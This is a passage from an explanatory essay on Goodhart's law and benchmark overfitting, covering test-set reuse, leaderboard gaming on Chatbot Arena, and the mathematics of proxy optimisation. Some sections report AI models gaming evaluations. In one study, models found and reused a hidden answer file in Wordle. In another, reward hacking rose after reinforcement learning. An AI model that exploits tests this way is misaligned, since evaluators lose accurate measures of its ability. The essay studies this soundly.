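AI researchers expected similar trouble with their own tests. For almost ten years, they had compared image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, on the same few test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two of these sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

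Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newer models lost less than the older ones. If reuse of the old pictures had caused the drop, we would expect the newest models to lose the most, because researchers had the most time to tune them to those pictures.

| Test | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
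| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the old pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

AlexNet was 26.4 points behind the best ImageNet model on the old pictures and 28.2 points behind it on the new ones. Across all the models, a gain of one point on the old pictures went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet pictures and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, and the rankings hardly changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes that there seemed to be no better way to do well on the new pictures than to keep improving on the old ones.

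Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate pictures for ImageNet, the models nearly matched their original scores. The comparison doesn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount, but it is good evidence that the gap did not widen as researchers spent more years on the same test.

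Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because entrants can adapt to one set of scores but not to another. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly under two percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Even among the top tenth of submissions by public score, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point.

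A stricter statistical test did find larger differences than chance alone would produce, especially among those top submissions, so reuse probably had some effect. Five accuracy competitions had large differences, but four of them had very small test sets, or data from very few people, and the fifth had a split that was not random. (All the authors of the ImageNet study also worked on this one, so the two come from overlapping teams.)

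A determined team can still overfit the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but some of its examples are the competitions with the largest differences, so they don't show how common the problem is.

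### Why reuse did so little damage

One reason is the size of the tests. If the true-or-false exam had 10,000 questions instead of 100, the best of 10,001 fresh guesses would beat the average by about two percentage points instead of 19. Finding the answers one at a time would take 10,001 attempts instead of 101. The largest accuracy competition that Roelofs and colleagues studied had about seven public examples for every submission, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 100 scores for every private task. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

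Another reason is that many models make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers were highly similar, which lets a test set be reused more times before models overfit to it. If two models agree on 9,500 of 10,000 pictures, comparing their scores gives information about only the other 500. Having many possible labels may also help, because ruling out one of 1,000 still leaves 999.

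Most entrants were also trying to build better classifiers, not reconstruct the answers. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in these competitions it was easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. This may not be true of other tests. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that many Kaggle users had complained in the site's forums about inflated public scores.

The school and Kaggle studies made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other, though they may seem to. The private part of a Kaggle test is like the parallel form in Koretz's district, with new questions of the same kind. Pupils did about as well on the parallel form as on the official test, and the large differences appeared only when the test itself changed. The Kaggle study therefore shows that entrants did not learn much about particular examples, but not whether their systems would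 have done equally well on a different test of the same ability.

### What changed with language models

ImageNet came with a fixed set of training pictures, which made comparisons between models fairly controlled. Many language-model benchmarks supply only the test, and developers choose their own training data. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) discusses "training on the test task", which means training a model on many questions similar to those in the test, with the same format and marking rules. This can raise the score without a comparable improvement in general ability, even if the developer never sees the test questions.

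This resembles what teachers apparently did in Koretz's district, and a fresh set of questions of the same kind would not expose it. The reassuring results from image classifiers therefore don't rule it out in language models. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rankings of language models can vary substantially even between benchmarks meant to measure similar abilities. Some developers may have prepared more for one benchmark than for another.

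One remedy, known as tune-before-test, is to give every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. This relies on diminishing returns, because a model that has already had a lot of this training gains little from more.

Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on practice questions for Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Each training step used eight questions. They then fitted this curve to the results:

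log-odds of the score = α + β × ln(1 + steps)

Here the score is rescaled to run from the model's lowest level to its highest, α reflects the model's starting performance, and β is how fast it improves with practice. Because of the logarithm, each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of practice by the same factor.

When neither model had been tuned beforehand, 18 extra steps were enough for one model to overtake a stronger one. Those steps multiply (1 + steps) by 19. If both models have already done 3,000 steps, the same multiplication takes 18 × 3,001, or about 54,000, extra steps. Chen and colleagues' curves imply that changing the ranking would take even more, at least 384,668 steps. This is probably partly because the stronger model also learns faster from tuning, so the steps both models share widen its lead.

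The exact figure of 384,668 steps shouldn't be taken seriously, because the plotted training runs stop at 3,000 steps. Training for more than 100 times that long would also require over three million practice questions. The experiment covers only one family of models and uses their size as a stand-in for ability. But the gains were already shrinking within the observed range, so the basic point doesn't depend on the exact number.

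Common practice also changes developers' incentives. Without it, the developers of two similar models can keep overtaking each other with small amounts of extra training, and the competition may never settle. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving up a rank is worth 1,000 training steps to a developer, and about four steps of common practice are enough to make overtaking not worthwhile. However, the method needs extra computing power, and it partly measures how well a model adapts during the evaluation rather than what it could do beforehand.

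Diminishing returns apply to each method separately. A model that finds where a benchmark stores its answers is no longer limited by the diminishing returns of solving the problems, just as residents of Hanoi who began farming rats were no longer limited by how many they could catch. Time spent looking for a new method may therefore raise the proxy more than the same time spent on an old one.

### More rounds can encourage real work

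In the earlier grading example, no rule could make studying worthwhile if an hour of it added one point each to the test and homework scores, while an hour of cheating or copying added three points to one of them. This was true because the teacher graded the student only once.

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the problem to several rounds. Knowledge from studying carries over to later rounds, but a copied answer helps in only one. Suppose there are three rounds, the test and the homework each count for half the grade, and the student has one hour before each round.

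| Hour spent before | Total grade points from studying | Total grade points from cheating or copying |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The student does best by studying before the first two rounds and cheating in the last. With ten rounds, the student would study before nine of them. If only a tenth of the benefit carried over, studying would still be worthwhile when more than five rounds remained. Harris and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the benefits of the useful activity build up faster than those of every alternative, some horizon is long enough to make it worthwhile.

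The condition matters because ways of gaming a score can also build up. If the student found a method of cheating that kept working equally well in every later round, an hour spent on it before the first round would add 4.5 points, while an hour of studying would add 3. Extra rounds would then never make studying the better choice. A district that keeps the same test for years has a similar problem, because what teachers learn about the test's style stays useful. Changing the test makes much of that knowledge useless, but pupils keep the maths they have learnt.

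This result is theoretical and assumes an unusually far-sighted student, who knows all the grading rules in advance and cares about the last grade as much as the first. A student who cared mostly about the next grade would cheat more often.

### When extra time matters

Calendar time adds optimisation pressure only if someone uses it to optimise. A ten-year-old benchmark can have few serious entrants, while a single Kaggle competition can attract 35,000 submissions. Extra effort raises the proxy most when each attempt informs the next, and much less when the attempts are independent or the method is already close to its ceiling.

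The effect of more time on the target depends on what the optimiser learns. With a large, varied test, it can learn skills that carry over to other tasks, as happened with ImageNet, but with a small or predictable test it is more likely to learn the test itself. A slow rise in the proxy does not guarantee safety. In one of Pan and colleagues' games, longer training eventually lowered the target even though larger networks had not.

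## How do incentives, capability and time combine?

In the simplest case, the three factors multiply. The model here is only an illustration. Suppose an engineer prepares a benchmark entry by trying different settings and keeping the ones that score highest. The number of attempts is

*N* = *s* × *r* × *T*

where *s* is the share of working time that goes into the benchmark, *r* is the number of attempts per hour and *T* is the number of hours available. Incentives determine *s*, because a bonus for the score draws hours away from other work, as it did for the teacher in the multitask model. Capability determines *r*.

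An engineer who spends half of a 20-hour week on the benchmark, at ten attempts an hour, makes 100 attempts. With a bigger bonus, faster software and a later deadline, the same engineer might spend all of 50 hours on it at 20 attempts an hour, and make 1,000. The share of time spent on the benchmark and the attempts per hour have each doubled, and the hours available have grown two and a half times, so together they increase the number of attempts tenfold. Each factor also matters more when the others are high, so an extra hour adds five attempts in the first case and 20 in the second.

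### Why ten times the effort adds so little

The best score grows much more slowly than the number of attempts. If the scores of individual attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. On a benchmark where a typical setting scores 70 and the standard deviation is 2 points, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the engineer's best score from about 75 to about 76.5.

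An attempt helps only if it beats every earlier one. After 100 attempts, the chance that the next one sets a new record is 1 in 101, and after 1,000 it is 1 in 1,001. The records also get smaller, because a normal distribution thins out quickly at the top. A new record beats the old one by about a third of a standard deviation after 100 attempts, and by about a quarter after 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, *K* is the number of versions of a method that a researcher tries before reporting the best. Competition raises *K*, and so does AI assistance, which makes each attempt easier. In the engineer's terms, competition increases *s* and AI increases *r*.

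The paper assumes that most changes to a method bring small gains and a few bring very large ones. Its example is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a gain exceeds *x* is (smallest gain ÷ *x*)^α. The median of the best result then grows roughly in proportion to *K*^(1/α). The last column below uses α = 3.

| Attempts | Average best, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Median best, Pareto distribution (multiples of the smallest gain) |
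|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 24.3 |

Under the Pareto distribution, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly doubles the best result, so extra attempts don't lose their effect as they do under the normal distribution.

The paper also argues that more attempts make published scores noisier, because the best of *K* results varies more from one researcher to another as *K* grows. This effect also depends on rare, large gains. If scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best result would fall from 1 for a single attempt to 0.43 for 100 attempts and 0.35 for 1,000. If every researcher then made 1,000 attempts, all their scores would be inflated, but by similar amounts. The paper calls its mechanism stylised and doesn't claim that gains follow a Pareto distribution in every field.

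### Where multiplying the factors goes wrong

The formula treats *s*, *r* and *T* as separate, but a change in one can change another. In the same paper, a researcher divides one unit of effort between finding the truth and improving the proxy, and chooses the share *e* spent on truth to maximise

*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*) × γ × (1 − *e*)

Here *f* is the return on honest work, *q* is the chance that reviewers verify the result, and γ is how productive proxy work is when they don't. Suppose reviewers verify half of all papers and *f*(*e*) = 2*e* − *e*². With γ = 2, the researcher does best by splitting effort equally between honest work and the proxy. If a new AI tool doubles γ to 4, the researcher does best by putting all effort into the proxy. If the tool does this by doubling the number of attempts per hour, both *r* and *s* double, so the number of attempts rises fourfold.

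Unlike the other factors, *s* cannot rise above 1, the point at which someone spends all their working time on the proxy. An engineer who already spends half their time on it can at most double *s*, however large the bonus. But an organisation can also respond to a larger reward by hiring more people, buying faster computers or starting earlier. These responses raise *r* or *T*, so a stronger incentive can keep adding pressure after *s* has reached 1.

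Extra time achieves little if the optimiser cannot find a better method. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of discovering an exploit. The chance of finding one within *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, 100 attempts give a 10% chance and 1,000 give 63%. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Capability therefore affects *p* as well as *r*.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a similar result in the word-guessing game Wordle. Models played ten games in a row, remembering the earlier ones, and could open a file where the researchers had hidden the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never used it in this set-up, although both exploited planted flaws in other games. For the three models that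 did use it, the ten games were not independent trials, because finding the file changed how they played the later ones.

Capability can also open up strategies that need no extra attempts of the usual kind, such as rat farming in Hanoi. On leaderboards that rank AI models by head-to-head comparisons, a developer can change which models are in the pool. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model could lift a favoured model by up to 15 places, though the usual gain was between one and seven.

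Several similar attempts are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) considers a developer who privately tests 27 variants of a model on a fixed benchmark and submits the best. The variants tend to get the same questions right, so luck raises or lowers their scores together. For a range of plausible correlations between the variants' results, the lead needed to rule out luck was the same as for 5 to 19 independent attempts.

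Luck can still have a large effect even when models are very similar, however. In one family of five variants that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation between variants was about 0.90 across individual answers but only 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The smaller test produced 91% of the random variation in the score, and the variants agreed much less on that test.

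### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Incentives, capability and time all affected Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The incentive to rank highly is strong. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

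Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers tested several variants privately and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

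The two sides disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle. It adds that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Private tests were common. In its *two year celebration*, LMArena counts more than 300 of them, alongside more than 400 public models.

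### How much did the extra variants help?

The published estimates differ by a factor of about ten, largely because they assume different things about how the variants differ.

| Source | Variants | Reported effect | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of simulation | 10 | About 100 points | True quality, by an assumed amount |
| Singh and colleagues, main text on the same simulation | 20 | About 50 points | True quality, by an assumed amount |
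| LMArena, simulation | 50 | About 11 points | Luck in the votes only |
| Singh and colleagues, live test | 2 | 17 points apart (1052 and 1069) | Luck only; the models were identical |
| Singh and colleagues, live test | 2 | 38 points apart (1059 and 1097) | Both; the models were related but not identical |

The two figures from Singh and colleagues' simulation cannot both be right, since testing 20 variants should help more than testing 10. LMArena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ.

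LMArena's own figure of 11 points is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. The 17-point difference between identical models in the live test is also consistent with luck, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points.

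But 11 points can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top-ranked model beat the 20th in 58% of comparisons. That implies a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place, so a gain of 11 points would move a model up roughly four places. In the live test, four other models ranked between the two identical ones. Hays and colleagues compare submitting copies of a model to buying extra lottery tickets. They prove that copies help when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first; copying a model with no chance gains nothing.

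When variants differ in true score, the top scorer's lead reflects those differences as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The top scorer would score about 42 points above the average variant. With enough new votes, that lead would shrink to about 38 points.

LMArena regards this lasting part as legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the votes reflect what people want from a model more generally. But more votes make a score a better measure of what Arena's voters prefer, which is still a proxy for that. For example, Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that seemed tuned to win human approval, and it ranked second. Users who then tried the official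 release noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

### What each factor contributed

Nobody outside Meta knows what share of its work on Llama 4 went into the Arena score, so we can't give a figure for *s*. The custom version suggests that *s* was above zero, and the commercial value of a high rank gave Meta a reason to raise it.

Capability can make up for a shortage of time when a developer has the money to build many variants at once. Meta could produce 27 variants, and Arena could test them at the same time. Testing them one after another, at a week each, would have taken about half a year.

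More time before release lets a developer test more variants, which raises the expected best score, but it also lets them collect more votes on each variant, which reduces the part of the score due to luck. Quadrupling the votes on a variant halves the standard error of its score. If a developer spreads a fixed number of votes over more variants, luck contributes more to the best score, because there are more scores to choose from and each is based on fewer votes.

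Private tests also gave developers data to learn from, which the formula leaves out. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. On Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The researchers then trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

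| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena objects that another AI model judged these answers instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the data would raise a real Arena score. But it suggests that a private test can make the next variant better at the proxy, as well as giving the developer another chance at a lucky score.

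### What Arena changed

Before the dispute, Arena could publish a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had been cast after release, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the provisional mark to every privately tested model until there are "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Developers who publish a score before the official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they intend to release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules.

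These changes deal with lucky scores and models that differ from the public version, but they do not limit the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues had recommended capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena still lets developers test multiple variants if it has the capacity, and gives them the results privately.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy for public copies. Each developer would rank its own models, and if the votes contradicted that ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest score among them. Submitting an extra copy would then give the developer little chance of rising by luck.

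### Has anyone varied all three factors?

No published study appears to have varied incentives, capability and time independently in one experiment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest. The researchers gave five models one of three prompts, which told them to win, promised rewards and punishments, or warned that they would be replaced if they failed. The stronger prompts made little difference to how often the models exploited flaws, and Claude and Gemini did so less often under the more stressful prompts. But a threat in a prompt may be a poor stand-in for an incentive, since nothing happens to a model that loses. The researchers tested time separately, in ten-game runs with three of the models, so the study cannot show whether time matters more when the stakes are higher.

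Other experiments vary fewer factors or change several at once. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had seven AI agents raise a public score until their time ran out, with and without a warning against shortcuts. This separates the effect of the agent from that of the warning, but the warning changes what an agent may do rather than how much it gains from a higher score. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three models through successive stages of training. In one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4% before the extra training to 41% after reinforcement learning, but the stages differed in method and data as well as time. Pan and colleagues varied network size and training time, but not the strength of the reward.

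*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a theoretical model of companies that have different production technologies and compete on the same leaderboard. It therefore combines capability with a shared incentive, but it mainly examines whether the companies' LLMs become more alike, not how much total effort the companies make.

An experiment with eight groups could directly test whether incentives, capability and time multiply. Researchers could recruit people to tune a program and assign each group a low or high bonus, slow or fast software, and a short or long deadline. They would record the number of attempts as well as the final score. If the factors multiply, faster software should increase the number of attempts by the same proportion whatever the bonus and deadline. If the proportion is larger when the bonus is high, people are probably responding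 to the faster software by moving more of their time to the proxy.

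## In theory, when does more pressure widen the gap or lower the target?

The simplest mathematical model treats the proxy as the target plus a random error. An optimiser that picks the option with the highest proxy score therefore selects partly for a high target value and partly for a large positive error. The effect of more pressure depends mostly on how common very large errors are, and on whether they tend to occur where the target is low.

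### Normal errors: the gap grows and the target still rises

Suppose a company interviews *n* applicants and hires the one with the highest score. The target is ability, and the score is ability plus an error, such as luck on the day. Ability and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The earlier figures for the best of 100 and the best of 1,000 normal draws were 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations. Multiplying them by 1.41 gives average winning scores of 3.55 and 4.58.

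The winner's score of 3.55 is the sum of ability and error. These have the same distribution, so each accounts for half the score on average, or 1.77.

| Applicants (*n*) | Winner's score (proxy) | Winner's ability (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Each increase in *n* widens the gap but also gets the company a better employee. The correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 among all applicants to 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. So the gap can grow and the correlation can weaken without over-optimisation.

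If the error is larger or smaller, the target's share of the winning score changes to

variance of the target ÷ (variance of the target + variance of the error)

This share equals ρ², the square of the correlation between proxy and target across all candidates. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses it to describe selection by a noisy benchmark. For large *n*, the proxy gain grows in proportion to √(2 ln *n*), and the real gain and the wasted part remain fixed shares of it. Only a better proxy changes those shares. If the company interviewed each of 1,000 applicants twice and averaged the scores, the real share would rise from one-half to two-thirds, and the winner's ability from 2.29 to 2.65. Interviewing another 1,000 applicants once each would take the same effort but raise the winner's ability only to about 2.4.

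### Heavier tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the same model but change the distribution of the error. They also measure pressure by the share of candidates kept, so keeping the top 1% means more pressure than keeping the top 10%.

In one of the main cases, the target has a limited range and the error follows a power law. Suppose the true quality of research proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reviewer's score adds an error of at least 0.1. The chance that the error exceeds *x* is (0.1 ÷ *x*)³. The scores have a correlation of 0.96 with quality, so the reviewer looks excellent.

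| Minimum score | Share of proposals kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Average quality rises until the funder keeps about 8% of proposals, then falls back towards 0.5, the average for proposals chosen at random. The fall happens because a perfect proposal needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a worthless one needs an error of 10. Under this power law, an error of at least 9 is only 1.4 times as likely as one of at least 10, so a score of 10 contains almost no information about quality. At a minimum score of 1.1, by contrast, a perfect proposal is certain to pass and a worthless one has a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.

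The same comparison explains the exponential and normal cases. With an exponential error that averages 0.1, an error one point larger is about 22,000 times less likely, however large the error already is. So once the minimum score passes 1, the advantage of good proposals stays constant, and average quality stays at 0.90 whether the minimum is 2 or 20. With a normal error, that advantage keeps growing as the minimum rises, so average quality approaches 1.

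El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation no longer improves the target, as with the exponential error, and strong when it makes the target worse, as with the power law. They formally distinguish the two by the correlation between proxy and target among the remaining candidates, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form.

If the target has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter, because extreme scores come mostly from extreme values of the target. This might be true of investments in start-ups, if a few succeed enormously and forecast errors are always much smaller than those successes.

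For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the share to keep, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, though. For the research proposals it gives 30%, whereas average quality keeps improving until the share kept is about 8%. The limit also depends on the tail of the errors. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, they estimate that the proxy remains a good guide until the share kept is about 1 in 50 billion.

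A correlation calculated from ordinary cases is therefore not enough to work out how far it is safe to optimise. We would also need to know how extreme errors are distributed, and those are the errors we have seen least often. The target may even rise, fall and then rise again as optimisation increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found this pattern in numerical calculations with a log-normal error, though they have no proof and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

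### When the error depends on the target

So far we have assumed that the error is equally likely to be large for good and bad candidates. In practice, error and quality are often related. For example, an answer written only to score well on a reward model may be bad for the same reason that its score is too high.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) removes the assumption of independence. It also adds a benign form and redefines the strong and weak forms by what eventually happens to the target.

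| Form | Proxy–target correlation among top scores | Target under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The hiring example is benign. The research proposals are a strong case by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but only a weak case by the 2025 one, because quality returns to 0.5 rather than zero. Anyone comparing results from the two papers has to check which definition applies.

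If target and error are jointly normal, the target's share of a high score becomes

(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the target, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the share is 0.8 if they are independent. It falls to 0.71 if *c* = 1, because more of the score is then error. If *c* = −1.5 it rises to 1.25, so the target goes up faster than the proxy.

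Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result, provided that the target varies more than the error. Without that condition, selection can lower the target. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the share is −0.25. But in that case the proxy and the target are negatively correlated from the start. If the quantities are jointly normal and the correlation is positive, stronger selection on the proxy always keeps raising the target, so over-optimisation requires some departure from this model.

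Their second example has such a departure. The target follows an exponential distribution, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur where the target is close to zero, its minimum. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for large errors, which tend to come with low targets. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the minimum score for selection is 10, the average target is roughly 0.01 when the error's density falls as 1/*x*³. It is only about 0.001 when the density falls as 1/*x*⁴, because in this construction a lighter tail comes with a tighter link between a large error and a low target. So the thickness of the tail does not reliably indicate the danger once target and error are related.

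El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection lowers the average target without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is thicker where the target is worse, so very high scores come mostly from terrible options. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the users' predicted satisfaction, calculated as if this habit were much weaker than it is. Across 100,000 settings, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on true satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They offer this as an illustration, not as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

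### Catastrophic Goodhart: a small movement with an enormous reward

Developers penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, hoping that this will stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

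The proof changes the model so that it still gives its usual answers almost all the time, but occasionally gives one with an enormous reward. If the chance of a reward above *t* is 1 ÷ *t*³ before training, we can make answers with a reward above *t* just common enough to add at least 10 points to the average reward.

| Reward of the rare answers | How often the model gives them | KL divergence (nats) |
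|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

As the rewards get larger, the model can give the rare answers less often and still have them contribute 10 points to the average, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. If that contribution rises slowly instead of staying fixed, the average reward grows without limit and the divergence still shrinks towards zero. This can't happen when the reward is normally distributed. Raising the average of a standard normal reward by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50 nats, however the model distributes the change.

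The target gains nothing because the model's answers have hardly changed. If the target is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the divergence is tiny, so the large reward must come almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart. By "catastrophic" they mean that the optimised model ends up no better than the starting model, which may be a waste of effort rather than a disaster.

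They prove that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. With an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both keep growing, in which case the target might still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed level. Making the rare answers more extreme then raises the divergence, so training has to lower it elsewhere, either by making those answers rarer or by letting the quality of the model's answers fall. Once the average reward is large, letting quality fall reduces the reward much less than making the extreme answers rarer does. This part of the argument is informal.

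The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target. As the penalty weakens, the target rises without limit, assuming it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues get the same contrast when they replace the penalty with a minimum score, so the contrast isn't specific to KL divergence.

They also show why independence is hard to give up. Suppose the target is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right whenever the target lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is correct on average at every level of the target, and its errors are light-tailed. But a proxy score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from a genuine 10, so the target stops improving. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero. It works out at 1, because options at the top of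 the noisy range need slightly less luck, but the target stalls either way.)

To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions they sampled looked approximately normal, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high rewards. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, far less than in the catastrophic case. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they measured the reward, not the error. Still, if the errors are light-tailed, over-optimisation of such models must have another cause, and they suspect that the error depends on the target.

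A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but the cap can create a new flaw in the proxy. For example, if a stock-trading agent is rewarded for profit and the developer caps its gains and losses, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

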